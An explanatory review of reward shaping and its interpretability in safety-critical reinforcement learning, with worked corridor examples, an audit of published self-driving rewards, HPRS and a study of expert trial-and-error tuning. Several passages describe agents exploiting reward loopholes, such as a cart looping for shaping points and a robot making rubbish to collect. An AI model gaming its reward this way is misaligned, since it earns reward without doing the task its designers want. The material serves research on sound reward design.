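# Interpretability of Hand-Designed and Learned Reward Shaping in Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning

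## Reward functions, reward shaping and what it means to understand them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. A designer writes a reward function, a rule that gives the agent a number after each step, rather than specifying what the agent should do in each situation. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent to maximize the total reward. Researchers have applied reinforcement learning to areas including robotics, games, driving and healthcare.

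The reward that people care about often comes too rarely to learn from. A car rewarded only on arrival may wander for a very long time before it earns anything. Designers respond by adding smaller rewards along the way, which is called reward shaping. These additions can speed up learning, but they can also teach the wrong behaviour. In safety-critical work, where a wrong action can injure someone, it therefore matters whether a person can read the reward, check it and repair it. People design some of these rewards by hand, picking a few quantities and deciding how much each should count. Algorithms learn others by fitting a function to data.

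### States, actions and returns

In a simple example, a cart starts on square A of a corridor with three squares, A, B and C, and there is a charger on C. The cart's state is the square it is on, and at each step it has two actions, forward and back. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as "always forward" or "forward from A, back from B". The only reward is 3, for reaching the charger, which ends the run.

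To compare policies one adds up the rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less. Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications*, give the standard formula for this sum, the return:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the first step, r₁ for the next, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a cart that goes straight to the charger gets 0 and then 3, a return of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. A cart that shuttles between A and B forever gets 0. An optimal policy is one whose expected return no other policy can beat. (It has to be the expected return because in most tasks chance has a say in what happens next. In the corridor it doesn't.)

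### Where a shaping reward comes from

The 3 points at the charger are the true reward, which measures the outcome people want. If the corridor were much longer, a cart moving at random would hardly ever find the charger, so the designer might add 1 point for every step nearer. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, writes this as R + F, where R is the true reward and F is the shaping reward. The agent trains on the sum, but people still judge it by R alone.

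A person can write the whole thing as a weighted sum of named features:

reward = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

For the cart, f₁ is 1 when the cart reaches the charger and 0 otherwise, f₂ is 1 when it moves nearer to the charger and 0 otherwise, and the weights are 3 and 1. This is a hand-weighted reward. The designer chose the features and weights and can in principle give a reason for each.

The alternative is a learned reward, whose form or parameters an algorithm fits to data on outcomes, demonstrations or preferences. To learn from outcomes, the algorithm varies the shaping reward and keeps the variations that raise the true return. To learn from demonstrations, it infers a reward that best explains an expert's states and actions, though Ibrahim and colleagues note that this may not match the reward the expert was following. To learn from preferences, it fits a reward model, often a neural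 network, to people's choices of the better of two recorded runs.

The usual link between choices and rewards is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. Write τ₁ and τ₂ for the two runs (trajectories) and R(τ) for the total reward that the model assigns to a run. Then

P(a person prefers τ₁ to τ₂) = exp(R(τ₁)) / [exp(R(τ₁)) + exp(R(τ₂))]

If the totals are 2 and 0, the predicted chance that the person picks the option with the higher total is about 88%. If the totals are equal, it is 50%. Fitting means adjusting the reward model's parameters to make the choices people made as probable as possible under the model. Only the difference between the totals enters the formula, so adding 5 to both doesn't change the prediction, and their absolute level can't be determined from any number of comparisons.

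A reward model of this kind usually replaces the true reward rather than adding to it. Bahrpeyma insists on this distinction because the guarantee described below applies to a shaping term added to a reward that is still there. Once a fitted model has replaced the true reward, the training signal contains nothing to check the model against, so the check has to come from human judgement or some measured outcome.

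### A loop that pays better than the goal

Return to the cart with its 3 points for the charger and 1 point for each step nearer. Stepping back is free. Going straight to the charger earns 1 on the first step and 1 + 3 = 4 on the second, so with γ = 0.9 the return is 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. Now let the cart step forward to B, back to A, forward to B, and so on without end. It earns 1, 0, 1, 0, …, and the return is

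1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26

The loop wins. A training algorithm that works perfectly will produce a cart that never charges.

Ibrahim and colleagues use the term reward hacking for when an agent finds a loophole that brings high reward without the result the designer wanted. In *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Devidze (2024) repeats a textbook example of a household robot that is rewarded for collecting rubbish and so makes more rubbish to collect.

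The problem in the corridor example also arose in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm set out to train an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. Klassen quotes their account in his lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016). At first they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

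### Shaping that leaves the best policies alone

The following year Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. Give every state s a score Φ(s), its potential, and let the shaping reward for moving from s to s' be the discounted change in that score:

F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

To see why this is harmless, add up the shaping rewards along a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, discounting them as the return does:

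[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

When the discounted shaping terms are added up, the +γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the next, +γ²Φ(s₂) cancels −γ²Φ(s₂), and so on. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is left. In a run that never ends, γᵀΦ(s_T) goes to zero if the potentials are bounded. In a run that does end, the designer removes it by setting the potential of every final state to zero. The remaining term, −Φ(s₀), depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return from that state therefore shifts by the same amount, and the ranking of policies does not change. Klassen adds that a policy close to optimal under the shaped reward is equally close under the true one.

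For the cart, let Φ(A) = 0, Φ(B) = 1 and Φ(C) = 0. A step from A to B now gives a reward of 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. The step back gives 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1, which is −0.9 after one step's discount, so each trip round the loop adds up to zero. The straight run gives rewards of 0.9 and then 3 − 1 = 2, for a return of 0.9 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.7, the same as under the true reward.

| Reward | Straight to the charger | Looping forever |
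|---|---|---|
| True reward only | 2.7 | 0 |
| Plus 1 for each step nearer | 4.6 | 5.26 |
| Plus potentials A = 0, B = 1, C = 0 | 2.7 | 0 |
| Plus potentials A = −2, B = −1, C = 0 | 4.7 | 2 |

The last row uses minus the distance to the charger as the potential, which is probably what most designers would write first. The loop is worth 2 here, and a forward step inside it earns a reward of 1.1. The straight run has gained the same 2 points and still leads by 2.7, so this is not the old bug, though it can look like it. Bahrpeyma warns about this misreading, explaining that single steps in a cycle can carry positive shaping reward, but the cancellation prevents a policy from gaining on other policies by cycling.

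The zero potential at the end of a run also matters. If we keep the third row's potentials but set Φ(C) to −4, the straight run is worth 2.7 − 0.81 × 4 = −0.54, which is worse than looping.

Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of added term is guaranteed to be safe if the designer knows nothing further about the environment. Other terms may well be safe in a particular environment, but someone has to show that they are.

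Klassen points out that the ideal potential would be the best return attainable from each state, since the learner would then have almost nothing left to find out. Designers don't know that function in advance, so they estimate it. One of the original experiments used a grid on which the agent received a reward of -1 per step and a move went in the intended direction at least 80% of the time. The potential was minus the approximate number of steps remaining, calculated as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. According to *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, potentials based on distances or subgoals can cut learning time substantially. Bahrpeyma reports Eric Wiewiora's result that, for simple learners that keep a table of values, shaping with a potential Φ is equivalent to starting the table at Φ instead of zero, provided the learner picks actions by comparing values within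 a state. The potential therefore works as a first guess about the task, which experience then corrects.

### What counts as understanding a reward

Devidze describes interpretability as how easily people can understand and diagnose a reward function. This definition is reasonable, but that ease is hard to measure, and the wider field has the same problem. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, a 2019 study of people reading models, criticizes papers for using "interpretability" to mean different things and seldom checking their claims against human performance on a controlled task.

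A more usable definition lists what a person should be able to do. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) proposes tests of this kind, in which people predict a model's output for a given input or work out what would have to change to make the output different. For a reward there are four such tasks, and the cart's original reward can illustrate them all.

- Trace a value to its reasons. The last step pays 4, of which 3 is for the charger and 1 for moving nearer.
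- Predict the value of a new case. A step back from B pays 0.
- Find an error. Retreat costs nothing, so the cart can earn the same point again and again.
- Correct it. Charge 1 for stepping back from B, pay 0.9 for stepping forward from A and nothing extra for the last step, and the loop is worthless.

The third job is much harder than the first two, even in this example. With γ = 0.85, the loop has a discounted return of about 3.6 and the straight run 4.4, so the cart takes the straight run. The loop has the higher return only once γ passes roughly 0.88. A reader could know every feature and weight in the reward and still not know whether it contains a bug, because that depends on γ, which isn't part of the reward.

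Experiments have tested how well people do the easier tasks. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) reports that 1,000 participants became slower and less accurate at working through a model by hand, and at predicting its output after a small change to the input, as the number of operations grew. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, also varied the kind of complexity and found that newly defined concepts affected people's performance more than repeated variables did. Neither experiment used reward functions, but both give some reason to doubt that a reward is readable merely because it is a sum. A term such as "safe gap", defined a page earlier, may be harder to follow than three separate terms about speed.

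Learned rewards of any size have a further problem, which is that many different rewards can fit the same preferences. Adding potential-based shaping to a reward model can completely change its step-by-step values without changing the optimal policies. The Bradley–Terry predictions also stay the same if the runs in each comparison begin in the same state and end at potential zero, and the totals are discounted returns. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the 1999 theorem towards a full account of which changes to a reward preserve optimal policies, and notes that combining several kinds of data removes some of the ambiguity. A high value at one step of a fitted reward may therefore reflect what people valued, or it may be an accident of which equivalent reward the algorithm produced.

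### Who is reading, and what they want to know

Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, include relevance to a human audience in their framework for judging interpretations, and think that discussions of interpretability often underrate the audience's role. Zhou and Danks go further. *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets to Validate Absolute and Relative Position Concepts* (2025) reports their argument that a model is interpretable only for a particular group, whether engineers, users or the people it affects, each with its own goals.

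For rewards in safety-critical work the useful division is between designer, auditor and operator. The designer has watched the cart go round in circles and needs to know which term is to blame and what will happen if it changes. An auditor did not build the system and has to judge whether the reward matches its stated purpose, which means asking where each weight came from and hunting for ways to earn points without doing the job. The operator supervises the agent in use, perhaps with seconds to decide whether to step in. Operators want to know why the agent is doing this now and what it will do next. Those are questions about the policy, and a table of weights answers them only indirectly, if at all. (Reward decomposition, which keeps a separate value estimate for each part of the reward, is an attempt to do better.)

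In the corridor, a little arithmetic is enough to work out the behaviour from the reward, because there are only two squares to decide on and two actions on each. Nobody can do that for a car with cameras. Instead, a training algorithm searches for a good policy and produces a neural network with perhaps millions of numerical parameters. The reward was used to correct the network during training, but a person can't look it up in the network. Training may have stopped short of an optimal policy. Several quite different policies may also earn nearly the same return, and the reward doesn't show which of them training produced. In situations that hardly ever arose in training, the network's choice depends on how it generalises, and the reward had little or no chance to correct it. Even the theorem about potentials concerns only optimal policies. Bahrpeyma notes that when potentials change during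 training, the set of optimal policies stays the same, but the learner's behaviour after a finite amount of training may differ.

A policy can also be easy to understand when its reward function is not. The policy "always forward" would be just as readable if its reward had come from an enormous network.

### Three claims inside one trade-off

Devidze describes an inherent trade-off between a reward simple enough to read and one detailed enough to learn from efficiently. People who apply this idea to hand-weighted and learned rewards are usually making three independent claims at once.

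One claim is that people can understand hand-weighted rewards. Devidze's comparison of design techniques rates hand-crafted rewards as interpretable and potential-based ones as not, because the latter assign a number to every state-action pair. These ratings are a specialist's judgement rather than the result of testing readers, and they seem to confuse how many numbers a reward produces with how hard its rule is to understand. For example, "minus the distance to the charger" produces a number for every square but fits on one line. Ibrahim and colleagues list rewards with many factors among the common pitfalls because they are hard to design and interpret, and published driving rewards can have many factors. A fair test would be to give people the formula and ask them to do the four jobs.

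Any claim that learned rewards perform better has to refer to the true return, or to something directly measurable such as collisions or deaths. The total reward the agent collected in training is not a reliable measure, since the looping cart scores 5.26 on it and never reaches the charger. The comparison also depends on how much work went into the hand-designed reward, so beating carelessly chosen weights is only weak evidence that learned rewards are better.

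Learned rewards are not necessarily harder to explain than hand-designed ones, because an algorithm can fit a short decision tree, or two weights in a formula that a person wrote, just as it can fit a large network. For ordinary prediction, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of the field, finds that models both simple and accurate exist for a great many real datasets. If the same were true of rewards, some learned rewards would be as readable as hand-written ones without making the agent perform worse. It might not be, because training pushes an agent towards behaviour that its reward function mistakenly scores too highly. A small inaccuracy in a simple reward could therefore do far more damage than the same inaccuracy in a simple classifier, where no agent is learning to exploit it.

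## Hand-weighted rewards for self-driving cars

Driving is a good place to look for such errors, because researchers have published many driving rewards and most of them are short. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a weighted sum is still the typical form. One example is the 2017 reward from CARLA, an open simulator of city driving:

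reward = 1 × Δdistance + 0.05 × Δspeed − 0.00002 × Δdamage − 2 × Δsidewalk − 2 × Δother lane

The symbol Δ means the change since the last step. Distance is in metres along the route, speed is in km/h, damage runs from 0 to 1, and the last two terms measure how much of the car overlaps the sidewalk or the opposite lane. Anyone can trace a value of this reward to the terms that produced it. A careful reader can also see that wrecking the car completely subtracts 0.00002 points, the same amount that the car gains by moving forward 0.02 millimetres.

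Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, went through the literature with that kind of care. They reviewed 19 papers, including every one they could find on reinforcement learning for driving at the top robotics and machine learning venues. They picked ten for close study and wrote to the authors to fill in missing details. They also drew up eight checks that anyone can apply to a reward:

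- **Unsafe shaping.** Does the reward pay for a way of driving, with no guarantee that this leaves the best policies alone?
- **Preference order.** When people agree that one drive is better than another, does the better drive get the higher return?
- **Risk tolerance.** How often could the car crash before parking earned more than driving?
- **Loopholes.** Has a trained agent picked up a bad habit that the reward pays for?
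- **Missing attributes.** Does the reward leave out an outcome that people care about?
- **Redundant attributes.** Do two terms count the same outcome?
- **Trial and error.** Did the designers adjust the reward until the agent performed well?
- **Incomplete description.** Does the paper omit part of the reward, the discount factor, the length of a step or the conditions that end a run?

Failing any of the first five checks shows a flaw, while failing any of the last three is only a warning. In the 2021 preprint, a missing attribute was also only a warning. The auditors counted eight things that matter in driving, such as fuel, obeying the law and the passengers' experience, and found that all ten rewards lacked at least one, though they acknowledged that this count was subjective.

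### Hints mixed in with outcomes

The check for unsafe shaping is based on advice from two standard textbooks to specify how to measure outcomes and let the agent work out how to achieve them. Crashes and late arrivals are outcomes, while staying near the centre of the lane is a method, and sometimes the wrong one. Knox and colleagues judged that 13 of the 19 papers rewarded methods, such as overtaking, steering straight and not changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, also penalises a car that moves over to give a pedestrian more room.

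Two more papers could be classified either way. One rewarded keeping to the right-hand lane when it was free, which is a legal duty in some US states but only a hint about how to drive in some other places. Classifying reward terms this way takes judgement when nobody has written down the true reward.

Terms for real outcomes can also conflict. A penalty for fuel use discourages hard acceleration, even when accelerating would avoid a collision. Knox and colleagues argue that a correctly weighted fuel penalty is tiny compared with the penalty for a collision, so an agent that maximizes the sum makes the tradeoff people would want. A hint has no correct weight in that sense, because the agent can earn more reward from it while driving worse overall.

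Some shaping, such as potential-based shaping, is harmless. Eight of the ten closely studied papers used shaping, but none separated it from the true reward or discussed any guarantee that it was harmless. Only two acknowledged that they were shaping at all. One of these, about a racing game, reported that its cars missed the best line partly because shaping led them to always try to stay in the middle of the track. Most of the eight also judged their agents by measures other than the return. If such an agent crashes a lot, a reader can't tell whether training optimized the reward poorly or the reward itself was bad.

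### Crashing halfway or staying parked

For the preference check, the auditors needed two drives that everybody would rank the same way. They chose a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway to its destination, and a car that never leaves its parking space. Nine of the ten rewards allowed the comparison. (In the tenth paper's task a collision seems to be impossible.)

Take CARLA's reward on a 1 km route. The crashing car collects 500 points for half the route and 3 for reaching 60 km/h, then loses 2 for ending up in the other lane and 0.00002 for destroying itself. That makes 501, against 0 for the parked car. Knox and colleagues worked out the returns for all nine:

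| Task | Crash halfway | Parked | Full trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA's own reward | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| City driving from camera images | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| City driving with a motion planner | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 549.6 |
| City driving with traffic lights | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Highway with overtaking | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
| Racing game | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
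| Crossing a junction | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd | about −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

Seven of the nine give the crash a higher return than parking. One of the seven is the racing game, which Knox and colleagues say nobody should judge by real-world standards. (The crash figure for the crowd is a correction. The paper prints −515.71, which leaves out the part of the penalty that depends on speed, though its later results match the full penalty.)

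The comparison shows only that a car certain to crash still earns more reward by setting off than by staying put. It doesn't mean that an agent trained on these rewards will aim for a wall. In every row, completing the trip earns more than crashing, and a crash usually ends the run, so the agent also loses whatever it would have earned on the second half.

The figures depend on assumptions about route lengths and speeds. Knox and colleagues list these assumptions, invite readers to try others, and expect the qualitative results to hold. They also add up rewards without discounting, although nearly all the papers discounted during training. Discounting would do little to fix the rewards, because with γ = 0.99 and ten steps a second, a crash 30 seconds away counts for about 5% of its penalty.

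### Kilometres per crash

Ranking a drive that is sure to end in a crash below staying parked is only a minimal requirement for a reward function. No real car is certain to crash, so a designer also needs to know the crash rate at which driving and parking have the same expected reward.

Suppose a 10 km trip earns 100 points, a crash halfway earns 50 minus a penalty, and parking earns 0. With a penalty of 10 the crash is worth 40 and beats parking, which is the mistake in the seven published rewards. With a penalty of 1,000 it is worth −950. Let p be the proportion of trips that succeed. Driving and parking are worth the same when

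p × 100 + (1 − p) × (−950) = 0

This gives p/(1 − p) = 9.5, or 9.5 successful trips for each crash. Those trips cover 95 km and the crashed one adds 5 km, so the break-even point is one crash per 100 km. A car that crashes less often than that earns more by driving than by staying at home. Knox and colleagues call this the indifference point, and their general formula is

km per crash = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × length of a full trip

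In this example, each kilometre earns 10 points, so a crash penalty of C cancels the reward from C/10 kilometres. If people want at least 500,000 km between crashes, the penalty has to be about 5 million, the value of 50,000 trips. A penalty of 1,000 is too small by a factor of 5,000, although it looks severe next to the 100 points earned for a trip.

Only two of the published rewards rank the crash below parking, so only those two have an indifference point, the crash rate at which driving and parking earn the same reward. That rate is one crash per 1.02 km for the reward for driving through a crowd and one per 0.11 km for the reward for crossing a junction. The auditors estimated the crash rate of a legally drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 by multiplying the rate for that age group by 37. A car at the crowd reward's indifference point would crash about 2,000 times as often as this driver.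 None of the nine rewards requires a car to drive as safely as this driver to earn more than a parked car.

The comparison with human drivers is rough because the crowd task uses maps 40 metres across, while the human figures come from ordinary roads and include only collisions reported to the police. These differences could account for part of the 2,000-fold gap, but probably not all of it.

The junction reward has three terms, all based on outcomes: −0.01 for every fifth of a second, −10 for a collision and +1 for getting across. It contains no shaping and is very easy to read. A car that never moves loses 1 point by the time the 20-second limit expires. If a crossing takes four seconds, driving gives the same average score when the car crashes on about one crossing in six. But the designers allowed 60 seconds when something blocked the car's view. Sitting still then loses 3 points, and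 the break-even rate rises to about one crash in three crossings. The longer time limit therefore doubles the acceptable crash rate in the situation where the view is worst, even though the reward terms are unchanged.

Designers would need a defensible basis for a penalty in the millions. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every term in money, and note that the US Department of Transportation used a value of $11.6 million per statistical life in 2020. In the invented example, if a kilometre of travel is worth $1 to everyone it affects, a penalty of 5 million is equivalent to $500,000 per crash. An auditor can dispute that figure more easily than a weight with no units.

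Other terms are harder to weight. The seemingly reasonable 50 points for half a trip give a car that always stops halfway the same average score as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest. Knox and colleagues would prefer the second, and most passengers probably would too.

### The car that learns not to move

A very large penalty can also prevent learning. Suppose that early in training an agent finishes half its trips and crashes on the others. Driving is worth an average of 70 points a trip if the crash penalty is 10, but about −2.5 million if the penalty is 5 million. In the second case, the agent correctly learns that it is better off parked, so it stops driving and gets no practice.

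Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen. One remedy is to start with a policy that already drives fairly well. Their more interesting remedy is to keep the true reward fixed, with the crash penalty that people actually want, but train at first with a smaller penalty. As the driving improves, the designer raises the training penalty until it matches the true one. The difference between the two penalties is a temporary shaping reward, and once it reaches zero the agent trains on the true reward alone. In the invented example, a penalty of 1,000 no longer makes parking the better choice once the car drives more than 100 km per crash, and a penalty of 10,000 becomes usable above 1,000 km per crash.

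The paper only proposes this, and leaves it to later work to show that agents can learn from rewards that pass the first three checks. Learning could be difficult near the end of the schedule, when the agent may drive hundreds of thousands of kilometres between crashes and so rarely experience the penalty it is supposed to learn from.

Experiments in *V-Max* (2025), a framework for training simulated drivers, illustrate both dangers on a smaller scale. A simple safety reward produced a cautious policy that made little progress. Adding a navigation term improved progress while keeping the driving safe. A third reward, which included incentives for higher speed and for comfort, produced the most progress but also more collisions and more departures from the road. It also produced the lowest comfort score, probably because the speed incentive outweighed the comfort term, although someone who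 had only read the reward would have expected the highest.

### Ranking requirements instead of weighting them

Most of these problems come from having to set numerical trade-offs between speed, comfort and collisions. In *HPRS*, Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2025) try to avoid this with hierarchical potential-based reward shaping. A designer writes requirements and sorts them into safety, target and comfort classes, and a program then computes the reward.

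Their main example is a car on a walled track. The safety requirement is never to hit a wall, and the target is to complete a lap in limited time. Five comfort requirements cover staying near the centre, keeping above a minimum and below a maximum speed, steering gently and changing the controls smoothly. In every state each requirement gets a score from 0 to 1. The safety score S is either 0 or 1, while the others fall gradually as the violation grows, so the target score T is the fraction of the lap completed. With C₁ to C₅ as the comfort scores, the potential of a state is

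Ψ = S + S × T + S × T × (C₁ + C₂ + C₃ + C₄ + C₅)

The shaping reward for a step is the change in Ψ, and the program adds it to a base reward of 1 for reaching the target. If the car is halfway round with every comfort score at 0.8, Ψ is 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.5. If the car then hits a wall, S and every other term fall to 0, and the shaping reward for that step is −3.5. Because T multiplies the comfort scores, the same lapse in comfort changes Ψ more at the end of the lap than at the beginning, a side effect that is easy to see in the formula.

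The researchers compared HPRS with other rewards on eight simulated tasks, including walking robots and a lunar lander. They trained ten agents per reward and ran each one 50 times. The results for the two driving tasks, with the rewards that did reasonably well, were as follows:

| Reward | Lap: safe | Lap: safe and completed | Following a car: safe | Following a car: safe and completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
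| Designed by experts | 74% | 74% | 97% | 97% |
| Sum with equal weights | 99% | 69% | 74% | 73% |
| Sum with weights halved by class | 96% | 75% | 82% | 81% |
| HPRS | 97% | 73% | 100% | 99% |

On the simple lap, HPRS did no better than an ordinary weighted sum. It did much better when there was another car to follow, and better still on a two-legged robot crossing rough ground, where it succeeded in 85% of runs, against 29% for the expert reward and 3% for the weighted sums. On a humanoid robot, the expert reward succeeded in 99% of runs and HPRS in 74%. Berducci and colleagues also combined safety, target and comfort into one score, on which HPRS was within five points of the best reward in all eight tasks. This is good evidence that a designer can get competitive results without tuning weights, though someone still has to pick the speed limits, the comfortable distances and the scale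 of each score.

The researchers then removed the comfort requirements to test their effect. On the lap, the requirements raised the share of time below the maximum speed from 36% to 99%, and the share with smooth control from 32% to 70%, but they lowered the share above the minimum speed from 89% to 48%. In the car-following task, one requirement was to keep at least a comfortable distance from the car ahead. Agents trained with that requirement met it 55% of the time, compared with 85% for agents trained without any comfort requirements. A second requirement, not to fall too far behind, probably pushed the agents closer to the car ahead. The list of requirements is easy to read, but on this point it would mislead a reader about how the car drives.

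It is slightly odd that comfort had any effect. The paper proves that the shaping leaves optimal policies unchanged, and the base reward doesn't mention comfort. However, the proof assumes no discounting, and the agents trained with γ = 0.99. The change in potential then splits into two parts:

Ψ(s') − Ψ(s) = [0.99Ψ(s') − Ψ(s)] + 0.01Ψ(s')

The bracketed term is the potential-based one, which does not change the best policy. The remaining term adds a small reward at every step for being in a high-potential state, including a comfortable one. This reward can change the best policy and may partly explain why comfort improved. Incomplete training could be another reason.

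The audit's calculation can also be applied to HPRS. Under the published formula, without discounting, a car's total shaping reward is Ψ at the end minus Ψ at the start, and Ψ is about 1 on the starting line. A parked car earns 0. A crashed car ends with Ψ = 0 and earns −1, which is less than parking, so HPRS passes the check that seven of the nine older rewards failed. A car that finishes the lap with comfort scores of 0.8 earns 1 from the base reward and 6 − 1 = 5 from shaping, a total of 6. Driving therefore earns the same as parking on average if the car crashes six times for every completed lap. Ranking safety first guarantees that a safe run scores higher than an unsafe one, but someone still has to choose how small the chance of a crash must be.

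Berducci and colleagues also tested the trained policies on physical one-tenth-scale cars with a laser scanner and a noisy speed reading. They varied the steering response, top speed and sensor noise in simulation so that the policies would still work on the physical cars. One car drove smoothly round a 21-metre track, and another followed a leading vehicle at a safe distance. The paper presents these as demonstrations and doesn't report crash rates for them.

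### Readable and unchecked

Researchers still write driving rewards by hand. A reward in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) sums nine terms, with coefficients ranging from 3 for a collision to 0.000025 for each time step. In *Beyond Policy Support* (2026), the reward for a valid drive multiplies progress by six factors, such as lane position, speed and comfort, then subtracts penalties for near-misses. The factors never reach zero, so bad driving reduces the reward for progress without eliminating it, whereas a safety violation in HPRS reduces the whole potential to zero. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) argues that earlier safety terms were too simple for real roads and proposes a more elaborate one.

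*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) classifies the reward terms that CARLA users have tried according to their purpose, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning* warns that too many terms can conflict and obscure the main task. Cataloguing terms does not show how much reward a crash yields, so a reward can have a sensible term in every category and still fail the parking comparison.

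Readability made Knox and colleagues' audit much easier. They could estimate the return of a crash from a formula, a route length and a speed, without a trained agent or recorded drives. They point out that nearly all their checks also apply to learned rewards. But to check a neural reward model, an auditor would need the model and realistic recordings of crashes to run through it.

Even so, the designers of seven rewards, and reviewers at respected venues, had missed a basic fault that a few lines of arithmetic would have exposed. An outsider would have needed slightly more than the published formulas to check the rewards, because only one of the ten papers fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and ending conditions. The auditors had to ask for the rest. Eight teams also told them how they had designed their rewards. All eight had started with a weighted sum and adjusted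 it by trial and error until they were satisfied with how the agent drove, which tests the reward only through that particular agent's behaviour.

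## How experts tune reward weights by trial and error

Designers normally seem to find reward weights by trial and error, even though the usual argument for hand-weighted rewards is that designers know the task and can put that knowledge into the weights. All eight driving teams that described their methods to Knox and colleagues had found their weights this way. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 people who had designed a reward in the past year, and 22 of them had refined it by trial and error.

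The designer picks some weights, trains an agent, watches what it does and changes the weights. For the first attempt, 15 of the 24 experts imagined how the agent would learn, 13 drew on their knowledge of how it should behave, and 15 borrowed someone else's reward. They could give several answers. Eighteen judged the result by watching the trained agent. Seven had seen an agent exploit a loophole and changed the reward to close it. When performance stalled, 13 changed the reward and 11 changed the learning algorithm or its settings.

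As in the driving papers, a bad reward and poor training can produce similar behavior. Changing a weight can appear to fix either problem, and the designer may never find out which one it was.

### A reward that suits one learner

Booth and colleagues studied how experts tune reward weights by trial and error, using a task called Hungry Thirsty. An agent spends 200 steps on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can move, eat or drink. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can't eat while thirsty. After drinking, it has a 10% chance per step of becoming thirsty again. The aim is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry.

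A reward for this task is just four numbers, [a, b, c, d]:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | a | b |
| Not hungry | c | d |

The true reward is [0, 0, 1, 1], and any other numbers are either an attempt to help the agent learn or a mistake. The researchers considered nine values for each of the four numbers, discarded the combinations that obviously favoured drinking over eating, and trained ten agents on each of the 5,196 that remained. They ranked the rewards by how many steps the agents spent fed during training, then changed one setting and ranked them again. If some rewards were better than others regardless of the setting, the rankings would agree. A rank correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

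| What changed | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.8 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor, 0.8 to 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 to 0.05 | 0.11 |

The reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] is an extreme case. Across 1,000 further runs, agents were fed for about 47 of the 200 steps when γ was 0.8 and about 6 when it was 0.99.

Some of the low correlations have less worrying explanations. Changing γ can change which policy is optimal, as it did for the cart in the corridor, so comparisons across values of γ partly concern different problems. Ten runs per reward also leave a lot of random variation, which pushes correlations towards zero. But the correlation across learning rates was just as low, and the learning rate, which controls how strongly each new experience changes the agent's estimates, has no effect on which policy is best. The researchers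 also trained four algorithms on 107 rewards whose best policy was the intended one, at least when food and water were close together. Five of the six correlations between algorithms lay between −0.08 and 0.13, and the sixth was 0.25.

A reward tuned until one agent performs well may therefore be a setting for that agent's learning algorithm, like the learning rate. Suppose the tuned reward subtracts 0.05 for each hungry step. An auditor might conclude that a step of hunger is one-twentieth as bad as a meal is good, when the designer may have chosen 0.05 because the algorithm learned with it and not with 0.1. Each number is still easy to read, but it no longer reflects a priority. Booth and colleagues recommend writing the reward down twice, once as a fixed statement of the task (the true reward) and once as an adjustable aid to learning (the shaping reward). None of the shaped driving rewards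 separated the two.

### Thirty people and four numbers

To see how people choose weights, Booth and colleagues recruited 30 participants who had researched, used or studied reinforcement learning in depth. They call these participants experts, though 17 were PhD students and 7 were undergraduates. Each had an hour to pick a reward, an algorithm and its settings for Hungry Thirsty, and the top ten earned a $10 bonus. The screen plotted the number of fed steps during training, so participants could see true performance as well as return. Every available algorithm could learn from [0, 0, 1, 1], but 97% of participants shaped the reward.

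The researchers then computed the best policy for each submitted reward by exact planning, so any failure came from the reward and not from poor learning. The intended behaviour resulted from 25 of the 30 rewards when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but from only 14 when they were in opposite corners. The other 16 participants, just over half, had worked on the task for an hour, but the four numbers they chose did not describe it correctly.

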